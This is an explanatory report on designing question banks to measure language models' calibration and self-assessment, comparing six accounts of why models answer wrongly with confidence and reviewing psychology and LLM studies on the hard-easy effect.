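# Measuring whether language models know what they don't know: how to design the questions

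## What does it mean for a model to know what it doesn't know?

In research on large language models, self-assessment is what a model reports or shows about whether it can answer a question correctly, or has done so. These models are programs that learn statistical patterns from a very large body of text and use them to write answers a small piece at a time. They answer many factual questions correctly, but they write wrong answers in the same fluent and assured prose, so a reader who cannot check the facts depends on some other sign of doubt, such as a low stated confidence or a plain "I don't know".

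Researchers test how far such signs can be trusted by asking a model questions with known answers and comparing its confidence with its accuracy. An item is one such question with its answer key and scoring rule. An item bank is a set of items, sorted by type and difficulty, from which researchers draw their tests. In this report, a model knows an answer if it gives that answer reliably, which doesn't imply understanding or consciousness.

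### Two separate abilities

A model can answer most questions on a test correctly and still be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong. Suppose a tester gives three models the same ten questions and asks for a confidence between 0 and 100% after each answer. Each model gets six questions right and four wrong.

| Model | Confidence on its six correct answers | Confidence on its four wrong answers | Average confidence | Share correct |
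|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 15% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| C | 95% | 85% | 91% | 60% |

A user who keeps only the answers above 50% confidence gets six true answers and no false ones from Model A. The same user gets all ten answers from Model B, including four false ones, and B's confidence scores don't help identify which four are false.

Models A and B differ in calibration and sensitivity. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. In an example from *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025), a respondent who reports 75% confidence over many questions is best calibrated if 75% of those answers are right. By that standard, Model B is perfectly calibrated. Model A is slightly off, because the answers it gives with 90% confidence are always right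 and those it gives with 15% confidence are always wrong. Sensitivity is how well confidence separates a respondent's correct answers from its wrong ones, whatever its general level of confidence. If we draw one correct and one wrong answer at random, Model A's confidence is always higher for the correct one, while Model B's is always the same for both, so using it to identify the correct one is no better than tossing a coin.

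Model C is as sensitive as Model A but badly calibrated. People can show this combination too. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, cite an experiment in which people's confidence ranked their answers well but was too high overall. Most real cases lie between the extremes. Steyvers and Peters report results for GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, on multiple-choice questions. In about 78 of every 100 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, the model had higher confidence in the correct one, but its confidence was still too high overall.

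Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". The response threshold is the confidence level above which a respondent answers instead of abstaining. At a threshold of 50%, Model C answers all ten questions and looks just like Model B. At 90%, C gives its six correct answers and abstains on the other four, while B abstains on all ten. A model that never says "I don't know" may have no usable signal of its own uncertainty, or it may have a good signal and a threshold that is set too low. A tester can't distinguish these cases by counting abstentions at a single threshold.

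The threshold for giving an answer can also change while knowledge stays the same. Nelson and Narens describe experiments in which marijuana made people give more wrong answers, and others in which high altitude on Mount Everest made people give fewer. In both cases, people recalled the right answer as often as before. Response bias of this kind can distort an ordinary correlation between confidence and accuracy, so Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warn against relying on it. A low threshold is not always a fault, since guessing is sensible on a test that rewards correct answers and doesn't penalize wrong ones.

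### Judging before answering and judging after

A respondent can assess itself before answering, when it has only the question to go on, or afterwards, when it has a particular answer to weigh. Nelson and Narens call the first judgement prospective and the second retrospective. They compare quick prospective judgements to those of a quiz-show contestant who presses the buzzer before the answer has come to mind. People make these quick judgements fairly well on general-knowledge questions, and they make them faster than they can recall the answer.

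Predicting whether you will answer a question correctly and judging an answer you have already given can be separate skills. *Metacognition about the past and future*, a 2016 experiment with 39 people, found that people's confidence after responding distinguished right from wrong responses much better than their predictions beforehand, which did no better than chance. People who were better at one judgement were not reliably better at the other. A test of whether a model can predict that it knows an answer therefore can't replace a test of whether it can judge the answer it gave.

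Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) measured both judgements in language models in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic. For the judgement after answering, they showed a model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability the model assigned to "true", which they call P(True). For the judgement before answering, they had the model answer each training question thirty times and calculated the share of correct answers. They then trained an extra output on the model to predict that share from the question alone. They call this prediction P(IK), the probability that "I know".

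### Four kinds of question, and a control

Which questions a tester asks matters as much as when the tester asks for confidence. A bank that is to reveal failures of self-assessment needs four types of item:

- An ordinary item is a general-knowledge question with a true premise and one checkable answer.
- A discipline-specific item also has a true premise, but people normally learn the answer by studying a field.
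- A trap item asks about real things, and its wording or its subject makes the answer that comes first to mind wrong.
- A fabricated-entity item asks about a person, place, work or concept that the tester invented, and the only good response is one that does not accept that it exists.

Each question about a fabricated entity also needs an obscure real control, which is a question with the same form and topic about something real but little known.

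| Item | Example | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | On which continent is the Atacama Desert? | "South America", with high confidence |
| Discipline-specific | In DNA replication, which enzyme joins the fragments of the lagging strand? | "DNA ligase"; a model that lacks the answer should show low confidence or abstain |
| Trap | What is the capital of British Columbia? | "Victoria"; failing that, doubt or abstention |
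| Fabricated-entity | What is the founding year of the Ostrell Rodeo Hall of Fame? | "I know of no such hall of fame", or a statement that it does not seem to exist |
| Obscure real control | What is the founding year of the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame? | "2013", or "I don't know" |

On the first two types, a confident correct answer is best, and a wrong answer does less harm if the model gives it with low confidence. On the trap item, the worst response is a confident "Vancouver", the province's largest city. People make this kind of mistake too. Nelson and Narens mention a respondent who retrieves "Sydney" for the capital of Australia and feels sure of knowing the answer.

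In the last two rows, "I don't know the year" is an honest reply about the Idaho hall but a weak one about the Ostrell hall, because it leaves in place the assumption that the hall has a founding year. A model can also make the opposite mistake and say that the Idaho hall does not exist. The Idaho example comes from Kadavath and colleagues, who used a question about the hall to illustrate an obscure fact. Their largest model gave an 18% probability of knowing the answer. The figure rose to 78% when they put an encyclopaedia article about the hall before the question, as it should when the article contains the answer.

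### How the choice of questions changes the verdict

A hypothetical model answers every question and always reports 95% confidence. On 100 easy, ordinary questions it gets 95 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. On 100 questions about when fabricated entities were founded, it gives a year every time and gets none right, so its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 95 points. On an equal mix of the two sets, the gap is 47.5 points. The model behaves the same way in all three tests, so a verdict such as "well calibrated" or "badly overconfident" depends as much on the tester's mix of questions as on the model.

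Measuring sensitivity helps because constant confidence doesn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. But sensitivity needs both kinds of answer to compare. The easy set yields only five wrong answers, too few for a stable estimate, and the fabricated set yields no correct ones. A useful question bank therefore has to include questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

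A bank made up only of invented names has the opposite problem. A model that said "that does not exist" about every unfamiliar name would score 100 out of 100 on it, but would be wrong about every real but obscure name used as a control. Without those controls, a tester would mistake blanket denial for good judgement. Using several types of question together also helps testers distinguish between rival explanations of a failure, which usually predict the same results on a single type.

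### From human memory to language models

The separation of performance from self-assessment comes from psychology. In 1979 the developmental psychologist John Flavell proposed metacognition, the monitoring and regulation of one's own thinking, as a field of study. Nelson and Narens then gave memory research a framework that most later work has adopted. They divide mental activity into an object level, which does the remembering, and a meta-level, which holds a model of what the object level is doing. The meta-level monitors the object level, for instance through a feeling of being sure, and controls it, for instance by deciding to keep searching or give up. In a language model, writing an answer belongs to the object level, a confidence report is evidence of monitoring, and abstention is an act of control. A failure to abstain can therefore start in either monitoring or control.

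Nelson and Narens's approach to self-reports also applies to language models. They treat a person as an imperfect measuring instrument and compare introspection to a telescope whose distortions need to be studied. On this view, a report of "90% sure" is behaviour to check against results, with no special authority about what is going on inside. In one of their experiments, students studied each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly, then recalled only 49%. For this kind of research, Nelson and Narens also wrote 300 general-information questions and collected data on how people answered them, creating what was in effect an early item bank.

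Kadavath and colleagues studied this question in language models with up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set by training). Their results were largely encouraging. When the largest model gave one of its answers a P(True) above 50%, that answer was far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. After training on trivia questions, P(IK) also separated known from unknown trivia well. In a random pair of one question the model could usually answer and one it usually couldn't, the first got the higher score about 86% of the time.

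The "mostly" in their title covers several gaps. P(True) was poorly calibrated without worked examples in the prompt. P(IK) trained only on trivia carried over well to arithmetic, but on a story-completion task the same pairwise figure was only 61%, where 50% is chance. When the researchers replaced the last option of multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. This weakness matters for any question where the right response is to reject what it offers.

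A model could also produce good P(IK) scores by learning which questions are hard for everyone, rather than which ones it can answer itself. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with different training data on questions that only one of the two got right. Each model's P(IK) was higher on the questions it got right than on those only the other got right, but only by five percentage points for one model (46% against 41%) and seven for the other (48% against 41%). So P(IK) reflected some knowledge specific to each model, but not much. The models in the paper were also mostly base models, which haven't had the later training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. Kadavath and colleagues expected such training to harm calibration.

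Steyvers and Peters call the evidence mixed. Some researchers find that models detect the limits of their knowledge, while others, working on medical questions, conclude that models lack essential metacognition. Steyvers and Peters attribute part of the conflict to different ways of measuring confidence. Implicit measures infer it from the model's internal probabilities or from how consistent its repeated answers are, while explicit measures ask the model to state its confidence in words or numbers. Internal probabilities tend to track correctness better than stated confidence does, so two teams can test the same model and reach different conclusions.

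*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, July 2026) reviewed a much larger literature and reached similar conclusions. It describes models' sensitivity as generally weak to moderate and reports that calibration findings depend on the task, with models underconfident on one coaching task and overconfident on several others. Early evidence also suggests that a single model assesses itself better in some subjects than in others. The answer scale matters too. In one study the review cites, over 75% of confidence reports on a 0–100 scale fell on three values, and a 0–20 scale gave more informative reports.

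## Why might a model's self-assessment fail, and what does each explanation predict?

A model that gives a wrong answer with 95% confidence may have had no information about its own accuracy, or it may have had some and answered anyway. Six explanations of this failure make predictions that a question bank can test. Nelson and Narens's distinction between monitoring (judging one's own accuracy) and control (acting on that judgment) helps to classify them. In the shared-difficulty, familiarity and consistency explanations, monitoring fails because confidence follows something other than accuracy. In the threshold explanation, control fails. The presupposition explanation concerns an assumption that the model never checks, and the field-dependence explanation concerns differences between subject areas.

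### The shared-difficulty account

According to the shared-difficulty account, a model's confidence reflects how hard a question looks for models in general, not for the model answering it. Developers train models on overlapping text, so different models could learn the same cues to difficulty, such as technical vocabulary or a request for an exact date. A model that relied on these cues would often seem to assess itself well, because questions that are hard for most models are usually hard for it too. It would misjudge itself on questions that are easier or harder for it than for other models. An early reason to take this account seriously is that Kadavath and colleagues found only a little model-specific information in their models' forecasts.

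Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested the idea on 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They looked for a model-specific ability to judge, question by question, what the model can do, beyond any signal it shares with others. They took between 421 and 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks (published question sets with answer keys), which covered general knowledge, many academic subjects, law, mathematics (two benchmarks) and scientific programming. The general-knowledge benchmark was originally a reading test, but they removed the passages. Before each attempt, they asked the model a yes-or-no question, such as whether it could answer without the passage. On five of the benchmarks, they also took questions the model had got right with full information and asked whether it could have done so with less.

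Two models can rank questions identically by difficulty and still give different yes/no judgements, because their thresholds for answering yes differ. Suppose both rank ten questions in the same order, but one answers yes to the eight easiest and the other only to the three easiest. They disagree on half of the questions, and an ordinary correlation between their judgements is only 0.33, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But in every disagreement, the first model answers yes and the second answers no. Moran and Whiting used a statistic called tetrachoric correlation, which draws on this pattern to estimate how similar the underlying rankings are, whatever each model's threshold. It assumes that a continuous signal with a bell-shaped distribution lies behind each yes or no.

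They calculated this correlation for every pair of models and then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying rankings that could explain all the correlations. On general knowledge, a single factor captured about 55% of the variation in confidence, far more than any other. So the models largely agreed on which questions looked hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. The academic and legal questions also had a strong first factor, though three or four factors contributed. The mathematics and programming results violated the method's assumptions, and Moran and Whiting treat them as exploratory.

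A shared ranking could still be useful, because the models' actual performance also followed a largely shared ranking. Moran and Whiting checked whether the two rankings matched, and found a correlation of 0.59 across all the general knowledge questions. They then kept only contested questions, meaning those that between 10% and 90% of models answered correctly and on which between 10% and 90% said yes. The correlation fell to 0.23, so one ranking explained only 5% of the variation in the other, down from 35%. For judgements made before answering, the correlation fell from 0.38 to 0.19 on the academic questions and from 0.43 to 0.08 on olympiad mathematics. But on the other mathematics set, the correlation for judgements made after answering hardly changed (0.36 to 0.34). Part of the general drop may come from the selection itself, because removing the easiest and hardest questions narrows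 the range of both rankings, which tends to lower any correlation.

Their other test, pairwise calibration, compares models directly. If confidence contains information specific to each model, then when one model says it can answer a question and another says it can't, the first should be more likely to succeed where the second fails. Moran and Whiting summarized this for each pair of models on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. The average was 0.04 on general knowledge and 0.03 on olympiad mathematics, which is more than chance but very little. They then scrambled the data so that each model kept its own link between confidence and success, but the two models in a pair no longer faced the same question. Pairwise calibration was higher in the scrambled data on nearly all the benchmarks. The shared-difficulty account predicts this, because when two models judge the same question,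 its apparent difficulty moves their confidence in the same direction and cancels out of the comparison.

Most of the small remaining effect came from pairs of unequal models. A stronger model that says yes more often will win many of these comparisons even with no information about particular questions. Among models of similar accuracy, the effect disappeared everywhere except on one mathematics set, where it came mostly from pairs in which only one model had been trained to reason step by step. When asked if they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it first and then reported the result. Moran and Whiting count this as computation, not self-knowledge, so a tester who wants a judgement before the answer has to check that the model hasn't already worked it out.

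Selected models were also asked the same yes/no question 20 times each, which gives a graded score. In pairs of one correct and one wrong answer on general knowledge, Claude 3 Haiku's score was higher for the correct answer 62% of the time. The average judgement of all the models predicted Haiku's results better, at 75%. For GPT-4o the gap was only two points (73% against 75%), and on the academic questions there was no gap.

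The paper's evidence doesn't fully support its title. A yes can mean 55% or 95% confidence, so most of the analysis would miss finer self-knowledge. The models also made their judgements before attempting an answer or about an imagined attempt, and they might do better at assessing an answer they had just given. None of the six benchmarks was designed around traps or invented entities. Moran and Whiting add that benchmarks often contain ambiguous questions, and that removing the passages probably made the ambiguity worse.

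Two other studies found a similar pattern with different methods. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), researchers trained two large models on exam questions and responses to predict which responses were correct. Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's correctness better than Llama did, although Llama should have had the advantage if it had private access to its own accuracy. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) examined how to decide which kinds of question a model that reads both images and text should hand off. Other models' average accuracy scored 0.84 as a guide, while the model's own answer probabilities scored at most 0.22. Those probabilities contained some information particular to the model, so the signal shared across models was dominant but not the only one.

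How hard a problem looks can also mislead a model. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of graduate economics problems without solving them. They recognized the hardest problems, but their ratings of the rest barely tracked their success. Red herrings (tempting but irrelevant material) lowered scores most on problems the models had rated easy. This may partly be because a model can only lose marks on problems it would otherwise have solved.

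The best evidence against the shared-difficulty account would be a model that is reliably more confident than other models on the questions only it answers correctly.

### The familiarity account

The familiarity account holds that a model's confidence depends on how familiar the names and words in a question are. Familiarity is often a reasonable guide, since a name that appears frequently in the training text usually appears with many facts. It misleads when a question asks for an obscure fact about a famous name. Isaac Newton published the *Principia* in 1687, and his mother died in 1679. A model has probably read the first date many times and the second rarely, but a question about either would contain the name Newton, so the familiarity account predicts high confidence on both.

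People use this shortcut too, and psychologists call it the cue-familiarity heuristic. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, point out that such shortcuts can improve a model's apparent self-assessment without showing that it has access to its own knowledge. To control for familiarity, they taught models fictional facts, then used ordinary trivia to train the models to judge what they knew. The models became better at judging their knowledge of the fictional facts, which the self-assessment training had not included.

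This is evidence against a simple form of the familiarity account, in which confidence depends on long exposure to a name. It doesn't rule out familiarity altogether, because teaching a model facts about a fictional person also makes the name familiar. A stricter experiment would expose the model to some fictional names without teaching it the fact being tested. Familiarity would explain the model's confidence if it were as confident about those names as about the ones whose facts it had learned, but the account would be wrong if confidence rose only where the model had learned the fact.

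Familiarity and shared difficulty are easy to confuse because rare names make questions look hard to every model, but the two explanations make different predictions when models are trained on different text. If familiarity drives confidence, a model trained mostly on Norwegian newspapers should be unusually confident about questions with Norwegian names in them, including those it can't answer. The shared-difficulty explanation doesn't predict this extra confidence. Both predictions are about the confidence a model reports, since a model could have an internal signal that it recognizes a name and not use it in its reply.

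### The consistency account

According to the consistency account, a model's confidence depends on how strongly its possible answers agree. The model draws each answer from a range of possible continuations, so a tester can measure agreement by asking the same question many times. If asked twenty times for the founding year of the invented Ostrell Rodeo Hall of Fame, a model might give a dozen different years. The account predicts low confidence here, which is appropriate. But the model might answer "Vancouver" all twenty times when asked for the capital of British Columbia, and the account then predicts high confidence, even though the capital is Victoria.

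The main argument for this account is that a model can't compare its answers with the facts, only with other things it has learned. If a false belief appears often enough in its training text, it can be as firm as a true one. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, studied what ten open-weight models learn when trained to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. The models gave their estimates before answering and without writing out any reasoning.

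With multiple-choice questions, Yax and colleagues could read both quantities directly from the probabilities that a model gives to the options. Accuracy on a question is the probability of the correct option. Consistency measures how concentrated the probabilities are on any option, correct or not:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if a single option has all the probability. A model that puts 97% on one wrong option and 1% on each of the other three has an accuracy of 0.01 on that question but a consistency of 0.88.

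For each type of question, Yax and colleagues trained the models on some topics and tested them on others. Before training, the confidence that models stated in words barely correlated with accuracy (0.04). After training, estimates from an output added for this purpose had a correlation of 0.73. The two figures aren't quite comparable because they come from different ways of measuring confidence.

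The errors show what the models had learned. On medical topics outside its training, Qwen3.5-9B's estimates correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). It greatly overestimated its accuracy on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing among four options, although its true accuracy was lower on many questions. In arithmetic, its estimates correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

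Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to distance from the training questions. The arithmetic topics were very similar, while the medical test covered separate specialties such as ophthalmology. When models trained on arithmetic moved to science or medicine, their confidence followed consistency again. Confidence was also closer to accuracy on individual questions that resembled the training set, and closer to consistency on those that didn't. The models learned to follow consistency early in training and accuracy only later. Yax and colleagues compare the later skill to what an outside observer could learn by watching the model's results in a familiar area.

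This is good evidence that consistency is what carries over to new subjects in small models trained for self-assessment. It doesn't show that a chat assistant's stated confidence follows consistency without such training, since the models' stated confidence barely tracked accuracy before training. The models were also small and compressed to save memory, and larger ones may behave differently, especially when they write free-form answers.

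*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on both sides. It tested two model families on 100 trivia questions and compared each answer with three further attempts. The models made 17 errors in total, and in six of these all the further attempts supported the wrong answer, so consistency couldn't reveal the error. But when a correct answer was paired with a wrong one, stated confidence was higher for the correct one about 95% of the time, compared with 77% to 79% for agreement between attempts. Such a large gap would be surprising if stated confidence were simply a report of consistency. However, three extra attempts are a crude measure of consistency, and 17 errors are too few for firm conclusions.

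A clearer test would use wrong answers that a model gives every time. The consistency account predicts high confidence in these answers, so low confidence would be evidence against it.

### The threshold account

The threshold explanation is that the model has a usable signal of its own uncertainty but answers too readily. One proposed cause is that common tests reward guessing, so developers have little reason to train models to abstain.

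The most direct evidence for an internal threshold comes from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The researchers gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option, rescaled to match accuracy on a separate set of questions. GPT-4o answered 63.7% correctly. The researchers then repeated the questions with abstaining as a fifth option and told the models that it was better to be safe than sorry.

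GPT-4o now abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted these abstentions about ten times as strongly as question difficulty or the other features that Kumaran and colleagues considered. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. GPT-4o did use its confidence to decide when to abstain, but inefficiently. For every 1,000 questions, it gave 229 fewer wrong answers but also 337 fewer correct ones, so accuracy on the questions it answered rose only to 69.1%.

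Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence causes abstention by altering the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. They measured how this activity differed between questions where the model was confident and questions where it was not, then added or subtracted the difference while the model handled new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest push towards doubt and on 7.0% under the strongest push towards confidence. They estimate that about two-thirds of the effect came from changes in confidence and about a quarter from changes in the rule that turns confidence into a decision.

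Finally, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated level, and raised that level in steps from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the level rose, and its original confidence still helped predict which questions it would answer. The instruction therefore seems to have moved the threshold and left the confidence signal largely intact. Gemma rarely abstained under the instruction that worked for GPT-4o, so the researchers had to rephrase it.

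These experiments support the mechanism behind the threshold account but don't show that models answer too readily. GPT-4o abstained too readily. When its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer even if the instructed level was only about 46%. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of questions, which is closer to what the account describes, but Kumaran and colleagues left it out of the analysis because it abstained so rarely. The study also doesn't rule out the shared-difficulty account, because it measured difficulty by GPT-4o's own success rate over repeated runs, which doesn't show how hard the questions were for other models.

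Park and colleagues found that models of similar ability had very different thresholds for claiming to know an answer. They asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both answered about 93% correctly. The published figures imply that Gemini claimed to know 97% of the questions it got right and 88% of those it got wrong, while Claude claimed to know 84% and 53%. Claude therefore flagged more of its errors, but it also correctly answered 82% of the questions it claimed not to know. A difference between the models remained after Park and colleagues corrected for readiness to say yes, so the threshold was only part of the explanation.

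A tester can check this explanation by asking the model to be more cautious. If the explanation is right, wrong answers should turn into abstentions much faster than correct ones. If both turn into abstentions at the same rate, the model had no useful signal to act on.

### The presupposition account

A question such as "When was X founded?" presupposes that X exists and that someone founded it. According to the presupposition account, the model accepts these presuppositions without checking them. People seldom write questions about the founding year of something that never existed, and a text that includes such a question usually goes on to answer it. A model trained to continue text could therefore learn to supply a year without checking that X exists. Kadavath and colleagues' largest model tended not to choose "none of the above", which is consistent with this account.

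This explanation's distinctive prediction is that a model can have the relevant knowledge and not use it. For example, a model might answer that it knows of no such place when asked "Does the Ostrell Rodeo Hall of Fame exist?", but give a year when asked in a new conversation when the hall was founded. The same can happen with real things. The question "In what year did Albert Einstein win the Nobel Prize for relativity?" contains a false assumption, because the committee singled out his work on the photoelectric effect. A model that can state what the prize was for might still answer "1921".

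Success on the direct question counts only if the model also accepts obscure real names. If a model fails equally on both forms of the question, the presupposition account is the wrong explanation, because the model lacks the knowledge it is supposed to be ignoring. Lower confidence in founding years for invented names than for matched real ones would also be evidence against the presupposition account.

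### The field-dependence account

Under the field-dependence account, a model assesses itself better in some subjects than in others. It might separate its right and wrong answers well in chemistry but hardly at all in law, even if it gets the same share of questions right in both. The model may have had more practice with clear right and wrong answers in some fields, and misconceptions may be more widespread in some fields than in others.

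The results of Yax and colleagues suggest one mechanism, since their models learned to predict their own accuracy only in areas close to the training questions. Moran and Whiting also found that GPT-4o's repeated yes/no judgements favoured the correct answer in 73% of pairs on general knowledge but only 63% on the academic questions and on mathematics. However, these benchmarks also differ in format and difficulty, so the gap may have little to do with subject.

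To support the account, a tester would have to match the fields on accuracy and question format and still find differences in sensitivity. New questions should also produce the same ranking of fields. If the differences disappear, something other than field explained them.

### The predictions side by side

The table below gives the confidence and then the sensitivity that each account predicts. The predictions apply when the model gets some items of each type right and some wrong. The last column pools fabricated-entity items with their obscure real controls so that there are correct answers to compare. Numbered ties mark cells where accounts make the same prediction.

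| Account | Ordinary | Discipline-specific | Trap | Fabricated-entity, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-difficulty | High if the question looks easy; fair, but near chance where models differ | Low if the question looks technical; fair in fields where models agree, near chance in others (tie 6) | High, because the question looks easy; near chance (ties 1, 2, 5) | The same for invented and real names; near chance (tie 5) |
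| Familiarity | High for famous names; fair | High for common terms, low for jargon; weak | High, because the names are well known; near chance (tie 1) | Low for strange names, higher for names made of common words; weak (tie 3) |
| Consistency | High if repeated answers agree; good (tie 4) | High if repeated answers agree; good, except on errors common in the field (tie 4) | High on shared misconceptions; near chance or worse (ties 1, 2) | Low if answers scatter, high if the name suggests one answer; good only if they scatter (ties 3, 4) |
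| Threshold | Lower when wrong, but the model still answers; good (tie 4) | Lower when wrong, but the model still answers; good (tie 4) | Lower when wrong, but the model still answers; good | Low for invented names, but the model still answers; good (tie 4) |
| Presupposition | No separate prediction for either, as the premise is true | No separate prediction for either, as the premise is true | High if the question contains a false assumption; near chance (tie 5) | The same for invented and real names; near chance on "When was X founded?", good on "Does X exist?" (tie 5) |
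| Field-dependence | May be similar across topics; varies by topic | May be similar across fields; good in some, near chance in others (tie 6) | May be similar across fields; varies by field | Low for invented names in some fields, high in others; varies by field |

These are tendencies, and a single item proves little. Each tie needs an extra item or a change to the test.

| Tie | Accounts that agree | Extra item or change | How the predictions then differ |
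|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shared-difficulty, familiarity, consistency | An obscure fact about a famous name, on which the model's answers scatter | Familiarity: high confidence. Shared-difficulty and consistency: low |
| 2 | Shared-difficulty, consistency | A question that looks hard to most models but that this model answers the same way every time | Consistency: high confidence. Shared-difficulty: low |
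| 3 | Familiarity, consistency | A question about the same invented name with an easily guessed answer, such as "In which country is the Ostrell Rodeo Hall of Fame?" | Consistency: higher confidence than for the founding year. Familiarity: no change |
| 4 | Consistency, threshold | A wrong answer that the model gives every time, followed by a request for more caution | Consistency: confidence stays high and the error remains. Threshold: confidence is lower and the model abstains |
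| 5 | Shared-difficulty, presupposition | A direct question about the assumption, for invented and real names alike | Presupposition: the model rejects the invented names and accepts the real ones. Shared-difficulty: confidence is still the same for both |
| 6 | Shared-difficulty, field-dependence | Fields matched on accuracy and on how much other models' results vary | Field-dependence: the difference in sensitivity remains. Shared-difficulty: it disappears |

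More than one of these explanations can be true at once. In the models that Yax and colleagues trained, self-assessment followed accuracy on some questions and consistency on others. The threshold explanation is also compatible with any account of where the confidence signal comes from, as long as the signal is good enough to use. Suppose a model's confidence follows consistency and its threshold for answering is too low. Asking it to be more cautious would stop it from inventing founding years for the Ostrell hall, because those answers vary from sample to sample. It would still say that the capital of British Columbia is Vancouver, because it gives that wrong answer consistently.

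## How should ordinary factual questions be chosen?

Ordinary items show how a model assesses itself when nothing in the question misleads it, so they serve as the baseline for the other types. Suppose a model averages 80% confidence on trap items and 70% on ordinary items, and gets 40% of each right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 40 points on the traps and by 30 points on the ordinary items, so most of its overconfidence on the traps is not due to their being traps. A tester can only make this comparison if the ordinary items range from easy to hard, so that some match the traps in difficulty. Each model must also get some ordinary items right and some wrong, because any measure of sensitivity requires both.

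Finding hard questions by collecting the ones that models get wrong can make a well-calibrated respondent look overconfident. Psychologists debated this problem long before anyone tested a language model.

### The hard-easy effect in people

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, trace this hard-easy effect to a 1977 paper by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, blamed much of the overconfidence on the choice of questions, rather than on the general flaw in human judgement that many psychologists had inferred from such results. They argued that people answer from cues that usually work. For example, someone asked which of two German cities is larger might choose the one with a team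 in the top football league, and be about as confident as that cue is reliable. Question writers like surprising facts, so they include too many pairs for which the cue fails.

To test this, Gigerenzer and his co-authors drew 25 large German cities at random and asked students about every pair. The students got about 72% right, with average confidence of 71%. On a conventional set of general-knowledge questions, students got 53% right, with average confidence of 67%. *The Overconfidence Phenomenon as a Consequence of Informal Experimenter-Guided Selection of Almanac Items* (Juslin, 1994) compared questions that volunteers had picked as good tests of knowledge with questions drawn at random from the same material. Overconfidence appeared on the picked questions and largely disappeared on the random ones.

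A simple example shows the effect of selection. A perfectly calibrated respondent answers 1,000 questions. It reports 90% confidence on 500 of them and gets 450 right. It reports 60% on the other 500 and gets 300 right. One tester keeps every question, a second favours questions the respondent got wrong, and a third favours questions it got right.

| Questions kept | Number | Average confidence | Share correct |
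|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| All 250 wrong answers and a random third of the right ones | 500 | 72.0% | 50.0% |
| All 750 right answers and a random fifth of the wrong ones | 800 | 77.3% | 93.8% |

The respondent looks overconfident by 22 points in the middle row and underconfident by 16.5 points in the last, although its answers and confidence are the same in every row.

Critics replied that question selection can't fully explain overconfidence. Griffin and Tversky (1992), in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, drew pairs of American states at random and still found overconfidence. It was large when people judged which state had the higher voter turnout, which they did barely better than chance. Random sampling keeps question writers from favoring surprising answers, but people may still not know how weak their cues are.

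Another reply is that the hard-easy effect can arise without any selection of questions. Michael and colleagues favour this explanation, which they draw partly from a 1994 paper by Erev, Wallsten and Budescu. On this account, confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it moves less than accuracy when difficulty changes. For example, if people's confidence moves only half as far from 75% as their accuracy does, they report 85% confidence on questions they get right 95% of the time and 65% on questions they get right 55% of the time. They are then underconfident by 10 points on the easy questions and overconfident by 10 on the hard ones.

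This raises a doubt about the German cities result, because the random pairs were also much easier than the conventional questions. In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) reviewed studies that used two-option questions and found that selected sets produced more overconfidence than random ones, even after they allowed for difficulty. A tester therefore has to control both how the questions are picked and how hard they are.

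### The hard-easy effect in language models

Michael and colleagues gave 11 models six sets of questions and asked for a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer. The models ranged from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, which were among the strongest models of mid-2025. The table gives averages over the 11 models, calculated from each model's published results.

| Set | Task | Average confidence | Share correct |
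|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Multiple-choice science questions | 91% | 96% |
| SAT-EN | Questions about a reading passage | 82% | 94% |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law-school admission test | 84% | 59% |
| LifeEval | Guessing a person's age at death | 61% | 53% |
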